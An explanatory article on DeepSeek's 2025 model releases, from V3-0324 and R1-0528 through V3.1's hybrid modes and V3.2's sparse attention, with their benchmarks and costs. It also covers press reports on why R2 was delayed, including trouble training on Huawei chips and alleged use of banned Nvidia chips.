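# DeepSeek's model updates of 2025 after R1, and the delay of R2

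## The first two updates, V3-0324 and R1-0528, and the models they started from

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company in Hangzhou, an arm of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Many observers expected an R2 within months, but DeepSeek did not release one that year. Instead, it updated its existing models, starting with V3-0324 in March and R1-0528 in May.

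Both updates derive from DeepSeek-V3, which the company released in December 2024. V3 reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so running it takes far less computation than its size suggests. This design is called a mixture of experts. Much of the network consists of sub-networks ("experts"), and a router picks 8 out of 256 for each token, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains.

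DeepSeek first trained V3 to predict text, using 14.8 trillion tokens. This produced a base model, which can continue a passage but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training then taught it to answer questions and follow instructions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the total training time as 2.788 million GPU hours, of which post-training took only 5,000. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base through a different and more ambitious post-training, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Both models have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run them.

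In February, Dawn's *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025) cited three people familiar with the company who said DeepSeek was speeding up the launch of R1's successor, which it had planned for early May.

### V3-0324

DeepSeek released the V3 update on 24 March with almost no explanation. The software developer Simon Willison looked at the files within hours and reported in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324* that they totalled 641 gigabytes and included an empty readme, the file that normally describes a release. A day later DeepSeek (2025) posted a notice of a few lines, promising better reasoning, web design and tool use. It recommended V3, with the app's "DeepThink" setting off, for tasks that did not need complex reasoning. V3 remained the quick model and R1 the slow one until DeepSeek merged the two lines in August.

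The four digits in V3-0324 are a date. DeepSeek had updated its earlier V2 model in the same way several times during 2024, so regular users had reason to expect more training on the same model rather than a new design. According to the company's technical note, which the Chinese blog 苏米客 reproduced, V3-0324 has the same base model as V3, and only the post-training method changed. Anyone who ran a private copy had to replace the weights and one configuration file.

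DeepSeek also changed the licence. It had published the original V3's code under the permissive MIT licence, but the model itself under its own terms, which allowed commercial use. V3-0324 came out entirely under the MIT licence, as R1 had in January, so companies that build on the weights can modify them and resell the result with hardly any conditions. Willison reports that on the day of release Awni Hannun, a developer of the MLX software for Apple machines, was running a compressed 352-gigabyte copy at more than 20 tokens a second on a desktop Mac that cost $9,499.

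DeepSeek's *Change Log* compares V3-0324 with the original V3 on four benchmarks. The score rose from 75.9 to 81.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 59.1 to 68.4 on GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. The largest gain, from 39.6 to 59.4, was on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the score rose from 39.2 to 49.2.

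DeepSeek reported scores of 84.0 on MMLU-Pro and 71.5 on GPQA for the January R1, so new post-training brought the faster V3-0324 to within about three points of R1 on both. The gap in mathematics remained wide, with R1 scoring 79.8 on AIME 2024 and V3-0324 scoring 59.4 on what appears to be the same edition. The V3 baseline reported alongside V3-0324's score almost matches the AIME 2024 score in the original V3 documentation. DeepSeek published no token counts with the scores, so it is hard to tell how much of V3-0324's improvement came from longer answers.

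V3-0324 is the same size as the original V3, although some of the press took it for a larger model. TechNode gave it 685 billion parameters, "a slight increase" on the original 671 billion. In its documentation for the original V3, DeepSeek explains that the download on Hugging Face, the site where it publishes its weights, comes to 685 billion parameters: 671 billion in the main model and 14 billion in a module for multi-token prediction. DeepSeek added that module to improve training by having the model predict more than just the next token, and it can also help the model generate answers faster. Willison (2024) had already listed the V3 base at 685 billion on Christmas Day, three months before the update.

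### R1-0528

DeepSeek was just as quiet about the R1 update on 28 May. A company representative told a WeChat group that it had finished a "minor trial upgrade" and that users could start testing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by GDN Online. DeepSeek had released R1 in January with a long research paper, but it gave the details of this update afterwards, in a WeChat post.

According to Zhitong Finance's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025), the post confirmed that R1-0528 still used the V3 base of December 2024 and that DeepSeek had put more computing power into post-training. DeepSeek also credited algorithmic improvements in post-training, but it did not describe them or say how much computing power it had added.

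The January paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the training that uses such computing power. For each training question, the model writes 16 answers. If the question has a checkable solution, simple rules decide whether each answer is right, by comparing the final number or running the code against test cases. The algorithm then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0 (ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The training step makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the process repeats with new questions.

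DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Although nothing in the procedure required long answers, its answers grew steadily longer as it began checking its work and trying other approaches. Late in the run, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. More post-training of this kind should produce a model that reasons at greater length and is right more often, and R1-0528 fits that description.

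NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528 Overview* (2025) reproduces DeepSeek's scores for the old and new versions. These are the main ones, in percent:

| Test | Content | R1 (January) | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | competition mathematics | 41.7 | 79.4 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 70.0 | 87.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot | programming in several languages | 53.3 | 71.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 63.5 | 73.3 |
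| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard expert questions | 8.5 | 17.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 49.2 | 57.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | broad multiple-choice exam | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 30.1 | 27.8 |

R1-0528 improved greatly on problems that take many steps to work out. It barely improved on MMLU-Pro, and it did slightly worse than the original R1 on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts. An unchanged base model would explain this pattern, because a model learns most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, and R1-0528 had no new pretraining.

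DeepSeek measured all of these scores itself and described its settings in reasonable detail. It allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer and, on tests that need sampling, averaged 16 attempts at each question, which removes most of the luck of a single attempt. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The baselines are also slightly inconsistent. DeepSeek's change log lists the old R1's Aider score as 57.0, while its table lists 53.3, so the gain is either 14.6 or 18.3 points.

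### What the extra accuracy cost

DeepSeek attributed the improvement on AIME 2025 to deeper reasoning. It reported that the old R1 used an average of about 12,000 tokens per question, and that R1-0528 used about 23,000.

On the 30 problems, the old R1 got 21 right and wrote about 360,000 tokens. R1-0528 got about 26 right (26.25 on the averaged score) and wrote about 690,000. The update gained about 5 correct answers for 330,000 more tokens, or roughly 63,000 tokens for each extra answer, compared with the old model's average of about 17,000 per correct answer.

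So the additional correct answers took nearly four times as many tokens each as the earlier ones. One reason is that R1-0528 reasons at greater length even on problems that R1 could already solve. Another is presumably that the remaining problems are harder. Whether the longer reasoning is worthwhile depends on the use. Someone who needs a correct proof or a working program may gladly wait twice as long to see wrong answers fall from 9 in 30 to fewer than 4. For a company that answers millions of routine questions, it nearly doubles the amount of text its chips have to generate. DeepSeek warns in its change log that complex reasoning tasks may use more tokens than before, and it set about shortening the reasoning in its next release.

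The example does not prove that length alone produced the gain. R1-0528 was also trained differently from R1, and some of its extra accuracy may come from better reasoning per token. Separating the two would require stopping R1-0528 at 12,000 tokens and counting the problems it still solved, but DeepSeek published no such test. The 63,000 figure is best read as describing the whole update on this one exam. That rate also could not continue for long, since R1-0528 already scored 87.5% and another doubling of tokens could add at most 12.5 points.

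### Hallucination and the small version

DeepSeek also claimed that R1-0528 hallucinated 45 to 50% less often than R1 when rewriting, summarising or answering questions about a passage. Hallucinating here means stating things that are false or that the source text does not support. A relative cut means little without a starting rate, and the software company Vectara had measured one earlier in the year. *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reports a rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. If DeepSeek's cut carried over to Vectara's test, which can't be assumed, R1-0528's rate would be between 7 and 8%. That would be a real improvement, but still about twice the rate of V3, the quicker model built on the same base.

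The lower score on SimpleQA is consistent with the summarization result because the two tests measure different abilities. A summary goes wrong when the model departs from the text it was given, and post-training can discourage that. SimpleQA supplies no text, so the model has to recall the fact, and the drop from 30.1 to 27.8 means that it gave the right answer slightly less often. DeepSeek's figures therefore give users some reason to trust R1-0528 more than the old R1 when they supply a document, but not when they ask for an obscure date.

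Alongside the large model, DeepSeek released a small one, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek made it by training a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba on reasoning that R1-0528 had generated, a technique known as distillation. *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the small model's score on AIME 2025 as 76.3%. The January R1, which is more than eighty times larger, had scored 70%. On the science questions of GPQA, however, the small model scored lowest of the models DeepSeek compared. Distillation evidently passed on a good deal of R1-0528's skill in competition mathematics, but much less of the knowledge needed to answer questions in physics or biology.

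## V3.1 and V3.2-Exp, which merged two modes and made long inputs cheaper

On 21 August 2025 DeepSeek replaced V3-0324 and R1-0528 with a single model, V3.1. Five weeks later V3.2-Exp changed the model's attention mechanism, which made long inputs much cheaper to process.

### V3.1

V3.1 has one set of weights and two modes. In thinking mode it writes out its reasoning before the answer, as R1 did, and in non-thinking mode it answers directly. The last token of the prompt sets the mode. DeepSeek's models put their reasoning between an opening and a closing think tag. A language model continues the text it receives, so when the prompt ends in an opening tag, the model writes its reasoning, then the closing tag, then the answer. When the prompt ends in a closing tag, the reasoning appears to be over, and the model goes straight to the answer. DeepSeek published the templates for both modes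 with the weights. In a conversation of several turns, the template drops the reasoning from earlier turns to save room in the input.

Little changed for users. The app's "DeepThink" button now switched between two tags instead of two models. Programmers kept the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, which now pointed to the same weights. Sebastian Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 had also started as a hybrid. Alibaba later returned to separate models, which were easier to develop and performed better at their respective tasks. DeepSeek kept the hybrid for the rest of the year.

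V3.1 also has a new base model, which DeepSeek made by training V3's base further on long documents. The first phase of this training used 630 billion tokens at input lengths of up to 32,000 tokens, and the second used 209 billion at up to 128,000. V3 had gone through the same two phases, but the first was ten times as long for V3.1 and the second 3.3 times, so V3's must have taken about 63 billion tokens each. The architecture and the number of parameters stayed the same.

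DeepSeek compared each mode with the model it replaced. A dash means that it gave no score.

| Test | V3-0324 | V3.1, non-thinking | R1-0528 | V3.1, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 68.4 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | 83.7 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | – | 17.7 | 15.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 29.2 | 33.5 | 79.4 | 84.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 43.0 | 56.4 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
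| SWE-bench Verified (agent) | 45.4 | 66.0 | 44.6 | – |
| Terminal-bench (agent) | 13.3 | 31.3 | 5.7 | – |
| BrowseComp (web search) | – | – | 8.9 | 30.0 |

In thinking mode, V3.1 was roughly level with R1-0528, slightly behind on science questions and slightly ahead in mathematics and programming. The large gains were on agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, such as the command-line tasks in Terminal-bench. V3.1 was tested on Terminal-bench and SWE-bench Verified in non-thinking mode, so its lead over R1-0528 there can't come from longer reasoning. DeepSeek attributes this lead to post-training on tool use.

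The size of the SWE-bench gain depends on the test set-up. DeepSeek reported a score of 57.6 for R1-0528 in May, but 44.6 in its August comparison, which used its internal agent framework. V3.1 scored 66.0 in that framework, a gain of 21.4 points over the August score but only 8.4 over the May score. The August score is probably fair to R1-0528 as an agent, since DeepSeek had not trained it much for that kind of work, but it understates how well the model could fix code in a set-up that suited it. The BrowseComp scores have a similar problem, because DeepSeek ran R1-0528 through a fixed search procedure but let V3.1 conduct its own searches.

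V3.1 could not yet combine reasoning with general tool calls, which it supported only in non-thinking mode, though thinking mode had a separate format for web search. The Decoder's *Deepseek’s first hybrid model V3.1 surpasses its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis thought this restriction would substantially limit the model's use as an agent. The firm scored V3.1 at 60 on its general index, against 59 for R1, and found that V3.1 used slightly fewer tokens than R1 when reasoning. DeepSeek (2025) announced "big gains in thinking efficiency", which suggests a larger saving, but the company was describing its own tests and the time to an answer.

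On 22 September DeepSeek replaced V3.1 with V3.1-Terminus, which mixed Chinese and English less often and no longer produced the stray characters that users had complained about. According to DeepSeek, scores rose from 31.3 to 36.7 on Terminal-bench and from 15.9 to 21.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, but fell from 49.2 to 45.0 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp.

### V3.2-Exp and sparse attention

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September, a week after Terminus. "Exp" stands for experimental, and DeepSeek called the model an intermediate step towards its next-generation architecture. The only architectural change was to attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it.

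For each token, ordinary attention computes a query and compares it with the keys of that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more its token contributes to what the model does next. The 10th token needs 10 comparisons, and the 100,000th needs 100,000. A text of L tokens needs L(L+1)/2 in total, which grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. The rest of the network does the same amount of computation for each token regardless of its position, so doubling the length only doubles that computation. Attention therefore takes a small share of the computation for a short chat and a large share for a long report or a whole code repository.

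DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) lets each token draw on at most 2,048 earlier ones. Raschka compares it with sliding-window attention, in which each token can use only the most recent stretch of text. A sliding window is cheap, but it can't reach back directly to a definition on the first page. DSA can take its 2,048 tokens from anywhere in the input, so it needs a quick way of finding the useful ones. A small added component, the lightning indexer, gives each earlier token a score, which the technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025) defines as follows:

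I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × ReLU( q(t, j) · k(s) )

Here t is the current token and s is an earlier one. The indexer has several heads, numbered j, and each head has its own query q for the current token. The dot product of q with the earlier token's key k is large when the two match. ReLU turns negative results into zero, and the weight w determines how much each head counts. Suppose there are two heads, with weights 0.5 and 0.8. An earlier token with dot products of 3 and −2 scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5. A token with dot products of 1 and 2 scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.1, so it ranks higher. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs its main attention only on those.

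At the model's maximum input of 131,072 tokens, full attention compares about 8.6 billion pairs of tokens. DSA compares about 266 million, or about one thirty-second as many. Each of the first 2,048 tokens is still compared with every token before it, which takes 2.1 million comparisons. Each of the remaining 129,024 is compared with only 2,048 tokens, which takes 264 million. On a text of 4,096 tokens, DSA reduces the count by only a quarter, from 8.4 million to 6.3 million, and below 2,048 tokens it saves nothing.

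These counts leave out the indexer, which still scores every pair, so its computation also grows with the square of the length. Each score takes much less computation than a comparison in the main attention, because the indexer has few heads and can work with 8-bit numbers. The indexer also needs some memory of its own, so the developers of vLLM, a program for running open models, had to set up a second store of keys alongside the one for the main attention.

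DeepSeek estimated the savings from its own service, assuming it rented each Nvidia H800 chip for $2 an hour. Near the 128,000-token mark, reading a token of input cost about 3.5 times less than with Terminus, and generating a token of output cost 6 to 7 times less, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent*. These savings are smaller than the 64-fold drop in main-attention comparisons per token at that point, presumably in large part because the indexer also takes computation and DSA doesn't reduce the experts' work. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the cost per million tokens fell from $2.30 to $0.30 at 128,000 tokens and from $0.60 to $0.10 at 32,000 tokens.

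### Training a finished model to use DSA

DeepSeek did not train a sparse model from the beginning. It added DSA to the base of V3.1-Terminus, in two stages.

In the first stage, DeepSeek froze the whole model except the indexer and kept full attention on. For each token, it added up the attention scores from all the main heads and scaled them to sum to one, which showed how the full model's attention was spread across the input. It then trained the indexer to reproduce that distribution by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This warm-up took only 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.

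In the second stage, DeepSeek switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained the whole model to work with it. The main model learned from ordinary text prediction, while the indexer kept learning to match the main attention, now only over the selected tokens. DeepSeek kept the two training signals separate, so it did not adjust the main model to reduce the indexer's errors. DeepSeek reports 15,000 steps of 480 sequences of 128K tokens each, or 943.7 billion tokens in total. The DeepLearning.AI article's figure of around 100 billion is too low.

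Post-training then used the same recipe, algorithm and data as for Terminus. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics, competitive programming and web search. The final model learned from examples generated by these specialists, then went through a single round of reinforcement learning on all the fields together. For reasoning and agent tasks, the reward depended on the result, with a penalty for length and a bonus for keeping to one language.

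### How much quality the saving cost

DeepSeek held post-training constant, so the comparison with Terminus comes close to isolating the effect of DSA, although V3.2-Exp also had the extra 943.7 billion tokens of training. Of the 14 tests that DeepSeek reports, V3.2-Exp did better on seven and worse on six, and the two models tied at 85.0 on MMLU-Pro. Its Codeforces rating for competitive programming rose from 2046 to 2121, and its BrowseComp score rose from 38.5 to 40.1. The clearest falls were on hard reasoning tests, from 21.7 to 19.8 on Humanity's Last Exam and from 86.1 to 83.6 on the HMMT mathematics competition.

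DeepSeek attributes the lower scores on these two tests, and a smaller drop on GPQA, to V3.2-Exp generating fewer reasoning tokens than Terminus. It says the difference in scores disappears with intermediate versions that generated about as many. That is plausible given how much R1-0528 had gained from longer reasoning, but DeepSeek did not publish the intermediate versions' scores.

Most of these tests pose short questions, so they are weak evidence about long inputs, where a model that ignores most of the text might miss something. DeepSeek's December paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), cites two later independent results on long inputs. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than Terminus in thinking mode. On Fiction.liveBench, which asks about long stories, it did better on several measures. The *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page of the research group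 Epoch AI lists a Fiction.liveBench score of 83% for the model, against 53% for the DeepSeek model of 21 August. Going by that date, the older model is V3.1, not Terminus, so DSA and the training that came with it may account for only part of the 30-point difference. None of these results shows V3.2-Exp handling long inputs worse than the earlier models.

In November, DeepSeek found that its demonstration code for the model put the numbers that encode a token's position in the wrong order inside the indexer. The error may have worsened answers for anyone who ran the model with that code before DeepSeek corrected it on 17 November.

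DeepSeek passed on part of the saving immediately. DeepSeek (2025) announced only that it had cut prices for programmers by more than 50%. The Decoder lists the prices per million tokens: new input fell from $0.56 to $0.28, input already stored on DeepSeek's servers from $0.07 to $0.028, and output from $1.68 to $0.42. The old prices had been in force for less than four weeks. The cost of processing a 100,000-token document and producing a 1,000-token summary fell from about 5.8 cents to 2.8 cents. A short question with 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer went from 3.4 cents to 0.8 cents. The steeper cut for output fits DeepSeek's estimates, in which the cost of generating text fell by a larger factor than the cost of reading it. The model also ran on Huawei's Ascend chips from the first day, as LMSYS's *SGLang Day 0 Support for DeepSeek-V3.2 with Sparse Attention* (2025) documents.

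### The final V3.2

On 1 December DeepSeek released V3.2, which has the same architecture as V3.2-Exp but had much more post-training. The computing power for post-training cost over 10% as much as pre-training. For the original V3, post-training took less than 0.2% of the GPU hours, though that figure leaves out the reinforcement learning behind R1. V3.2 could also use tools while thinking, which V3.1 could do only for web search, and it kept its reasoning from one tool call to the next. DeepSeek trained it for this on more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 prompts. The HMMT score rose from V3.2-Exp's 83.6 to 92.5, and SWE-bench Verified from 67.8 to 73.1. On AIME 2025, V3.2 scored 93.1 using an average of 16,000 tokens per question, while R1-0528 scored 87.5 using about 23,000.

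A variant called V3.2-Speciale shows how much accuracy DeepSeek gave up by keeping V3.2's reasoning short. The company trained it only on reasoning data, with a weaker penalty for length, and added methods from its work on mathematical proofs. Speciale scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. It scored 96.0 on AIME 2025 but used 23,000 tokens per question. Over the 30 problems, it used 210,000 more tokens than V3.2 for less than one additional correct answer, whereas R1-0528 in May had used 63,000 tokens per additional answer. DeepSeek offered Speciale only through a temporary address, without tool use, and closed it on 15 December.

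Every full-size model DeepSeek released in 2025 descends from the V3 base of December 2024. R1, V3-0324 and R1-0528 used that base unchanged. V3.1 added 839 billion tokens of training and V3.2-Exp another 946 billion, about 1.8 trillion in all, compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained V3. The additional training went into long inputs and the new attention mechanism, and it seems to have done little for broad knowledge. R1-0528 scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro in May, and V3.2 scored the same in December. There was still room to improve, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.1 in the same December comparison. Over the same months DeepSeek's score on HMMT rose from 79.4 to 92.5.

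## The delay of R2 and the reported trouble with Huawei chips

DeepSeek never released a model called R2. Almost everything outsiders know about the reasons comes from anonymous sources in news stories, usually two or three per story. Different sources blamed the founder's dissatisfaction with the model, a shortage of Nvidia chips, and a failed attempt to train on Huawei chips.

### The reports of 2025

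The expectation that R2 would launch by May comes from a Reuters story that Dawn carried in February. DeepSeek hoped R2 would write better code and reason in languages other than English. The company did not respond to Reuters. A person familiar with official thinking said Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so its silence then and later is hard to interpret.

In May DeepSeek released R1-0528 instead of R2. On 26 June The Information blamed R2's delay on US export controls, which restrict the AI chips companies may sell to China. Two people told the outlet that DeepSeek had worked on R2 for several months and that its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not yet satisfied with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek’s newest model delayed by GPU export restrictions* (2025). The chip in short supply was the H20, a slower Nvidia model for the Chinese market,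 whose export the US government had stopped in April.

SiliconANGLE took the shortage to mean that DeepSeek could not improve R2, but The Information's opening lines said that Chinese customers might adopt R2 more slowly than R1 because they lacked the chips to run it. A shortage of chips for inference, the running of a finished model, could be a reason to delay a launch, but it does not show that training had stalled. The same story said DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips, some 30,000 of them H20s. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, which would occupy 2,048 chips for about eight weeks. DeepSeek probably needed many of its chips for other work, but it seems to have had enough to train another model of V3's size.

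On 14 August the Financial Times, citing three unnamed people, reported a new reason for the delay. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) summarises their account. After R1 came out, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems training R2 on them. Huawei sent engineers to help on site, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources also said that Huawei's chips were less stable than Nvidia's and had slower links between chips and worse software.

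SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) says that Liang had told employees he was disappointed with R2's progress and wanted more time for it, which fits the June report. *DeepSeek Delays R2 After Huawei Ascend Training Failures*, a digest of the story by the aggregator Particle.news, adds that data labelling, the preparation of training examples, took longer than planned. If so, R2 would have been somewhat late whichever chips DeepSeek used.

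The story looks better attested than it is because it spread so widely. SiliconANGLE credits the three sources to Reuters, but the Reuters item by Mishra (2025), *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues*, only relays the Financial Times. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis also wrote that Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next-generation model, and said it had already reported this in an earlier review of the company. It is unclear whether SemiAnalysis had spoken to different people than the Financial Times had.

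The summaries also disagree about when the official pressure began. SiliconANGLE places it after the H20 ban in April, while insideHPC and The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* place it after R1's release in January. The date matters because a switch of chips in late April would hardly have left time for a launch in early May anyway. None of these accounts gives the number of chips in the failed run, the model of Ascend chip, or the stage of training at which the trouble arose. DeepSeek and Huawei appear not to have publicly confirmed or denied the failure.

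Two weeks later, on 29 August, three people told The Information that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its smaller models on Huawei chips and to keep using Nvidia's for the largest. This is compatible with the Financial Times account, since training gets harder as the number of chips grows.

### Why training is harder than inference

To train a large model, a company spreads the work over thousands of chips. Each holds part of the model and processes part of the data. At every step the chips combine their results to update the model's parameters, and they can't start the next step until that exchange is complete. A slow chip delays all the others, and a broken one normally stops the run. Engineers must then replace it and restart from the last saved copy of the model. In inference, small groups of chips answer separate requests, so if one group fails, the service can send its requests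 to another.

Even if each chip rarely fails, a run on thousands of chips can be interrupted often. Suppose, as an illustration not based on any real chip, that each chip fails once in five years, or 43,800 hours. A run on 5,000 chips then has a failure about every nine hours. If the engineers save the model every hour, a failure destroys about half an hour of work on average, and restarting might take another half hour, so the run loses about 11% of its time. If each chip fails once a year instead, the run has a failure every 1.75 hours and loses more than 40% of its time.

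If the same 5,000 chips do inference in groups of 16, a failure takes 16 chips, or 0.3% of the capacity, out of service, and the rest keep running. A chip that fails too often for a large training run can therefore still be useful for answering requests.

The weaknesses that the Financial Times's sources described all do more damage in training than in inference. Poor stability makes failures more frequent. Slow links leave chips idle while they wait for each other's results, which is why Epoch AI treats link speed as a crucial measure of training hardware. The software problem is partly that developers are used to Nvidia's tools. According to SiliconANGLE's June article, DeepSeek had optimised R1 and R2 for Nvidia's chips, and Huawei's do not support CUDA, the Nvidia software on which almost all Chinese developers are thought to rely. Moving to Ascend meant rewriting and retesting much of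 the code that makes training fast.

The Financial Times also quoted Ritwik Gupta, who studies AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Gupta attributed Huawei's trouble to "growing pains" and said it was "a matter of time" before leading models were trained on its chips.

### UE8M0 and the coming Chinese chips

DeepSeek released V3.1 a week after the Financial Times story and mentioned on WeChat that the model used a "UE8M0 FP8 Scale". Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* reports that DeepSeek added in a comment under the post that this format was for the next generation of Chinese chips. Fortune (2025) translates DeepSeek's description of the chips as "soon-to-be-released".

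FP8 numbers take up 8 bits each, half the memory of the more common 16-bit numbers. Eight bits can cover only a narrow range of values, so the software divides the numbers into blocks, stores a scale for each block, and multiplies every number in the block by that scale. UE8M0 is a format for these scales. The name stands for "unsigned, 8 exponent bits, 0 mantissa bits", so the format can store only powers of two. For instance, the code 130 means 2^(130−127), or 8.

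Scales that are powers of two are easy for a chip to apply. Suppose a number in the block is 1.5 × 2². Multiplying it by a scale of 8 gives 1.5 × 2⁵, so the chip only has to add 3 to the exponent. With a scale of 7.3, it would also have to multiply 1.5 by 7.3, which takes more circuitry. But the software has to round every scale to a power of two, so the scales fit the numbers less closely.

UE8M0 can't represent zero or negative numbers, so it can't hold a model's parameters. They presumably stayed in E4M3, the FP8 format DeepSeek had used before, and only their scales changed. The Decoder, however, describes the change as a move away from E4M3. Geopolitechs says UE8M0 reduces memory traffic by 75%, but gives no source. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers would save that much, but DeepSeek had already trained V3 with 8-bit numbers, so new scales could save very little more.

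Even so, shares in the chip designers Cambricon and Hygon rose by the exchange's daily limit, and those of the manufacturer SMIC rose 14%. Cambricon and Moore Threads already sold chips with native FP8 support, which Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, lacked. Many people still assumed DeepSeek meant a Huawei chip. Geopolitechs cites a Phoenix News report that nearly all the leading Chinese chipmakers were in talks with DeepSeek.

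At most, the remark suggests that DeepSeek wanted its models to run well on upcoming Chinese chips. It is not evidence that DeepSeek had trained V3.1 on Chinese chips, because the hardware DeepSeek described was not yet out, and a developer can round scales to powers of two on any chip, including Nvidia's. The format is also part of an industry standard that Nvidia's Blackwell chips support.

V3.2-Exp is similar evidence, because it ran on Ascend from its release in September but that support was for inference. Even for inference, the switch to Ascend was incomplete, as SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that Western hardware still generated most of DeepSeek's tokens.

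### Whether V3.1 took R2's place

R2 may also have disappeared for the simpler reason that V3.1 combined the quick model and the reasoning model, which left DeepSeek with no separate R line to continue. This would explain why the next major model The Information described, in January 2026, was V4, a successor to V3. The merger might also explain the rumours of mid-August 2025 that R2 was only weeks away, since V3.1 came out a week later.

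It is less convincing as an explanation of the delay. V3.1 came three months after the planned date for R2, still used V3's base model and reasoned about as well as R1-0528. If this was the model that Liang had been holding back, DeepSeek had gained little from the extra months except on agent tasks. SemiAnalysis's reference to a "next generation model" suggests a more ambitious model, probably with a new base. DeepSeek did not release one until V4.

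The Huawei explanation also leaves part of the delay unexplained. DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia by mid-August 2025, but V4 came out eight months later, in April 2026. Some of that time must have gone into a much bigger training run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, the larger of two models, as having 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Measured roughly by multiplying active parameters by tokens, V4-Pro needed about three times as much computation as V3. With the same 2,048 chips working at the same rate, training would have taken more than five months.

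DeepSeek also redesigned the attention mechanism and the connections between layers, and replaced the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. It may well have lost the spring of 2025 to a failed run on Ascend, but that run is unlikely to explain the whole eleven months between the planned launch of R2 and the release of V4.

### The Nvidia chips

Most summaries of the Financial Times story do not specify which Nvidia chips DeepSeek went back to, but Particle.news names the H20. On 10 December 2025 The Information published *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, in which six people said DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H20 and which the United States bars from export to China. They said smugglers had the servers delivered to data centres in countries that could legally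 buy them, then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China.

Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It called such smuggling far-fetched but promised to pursue any tip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the US government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy objected to politicising trade and technology but did not address the allegation.

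The official's statement supports the December report, but nobody outside the government can check it without the underlying evidence. If both are right, DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia chips for its largest model well after the reported failure on Ascend, as The Information's sources had said in August.

### DeepSeek and Huawei since V4

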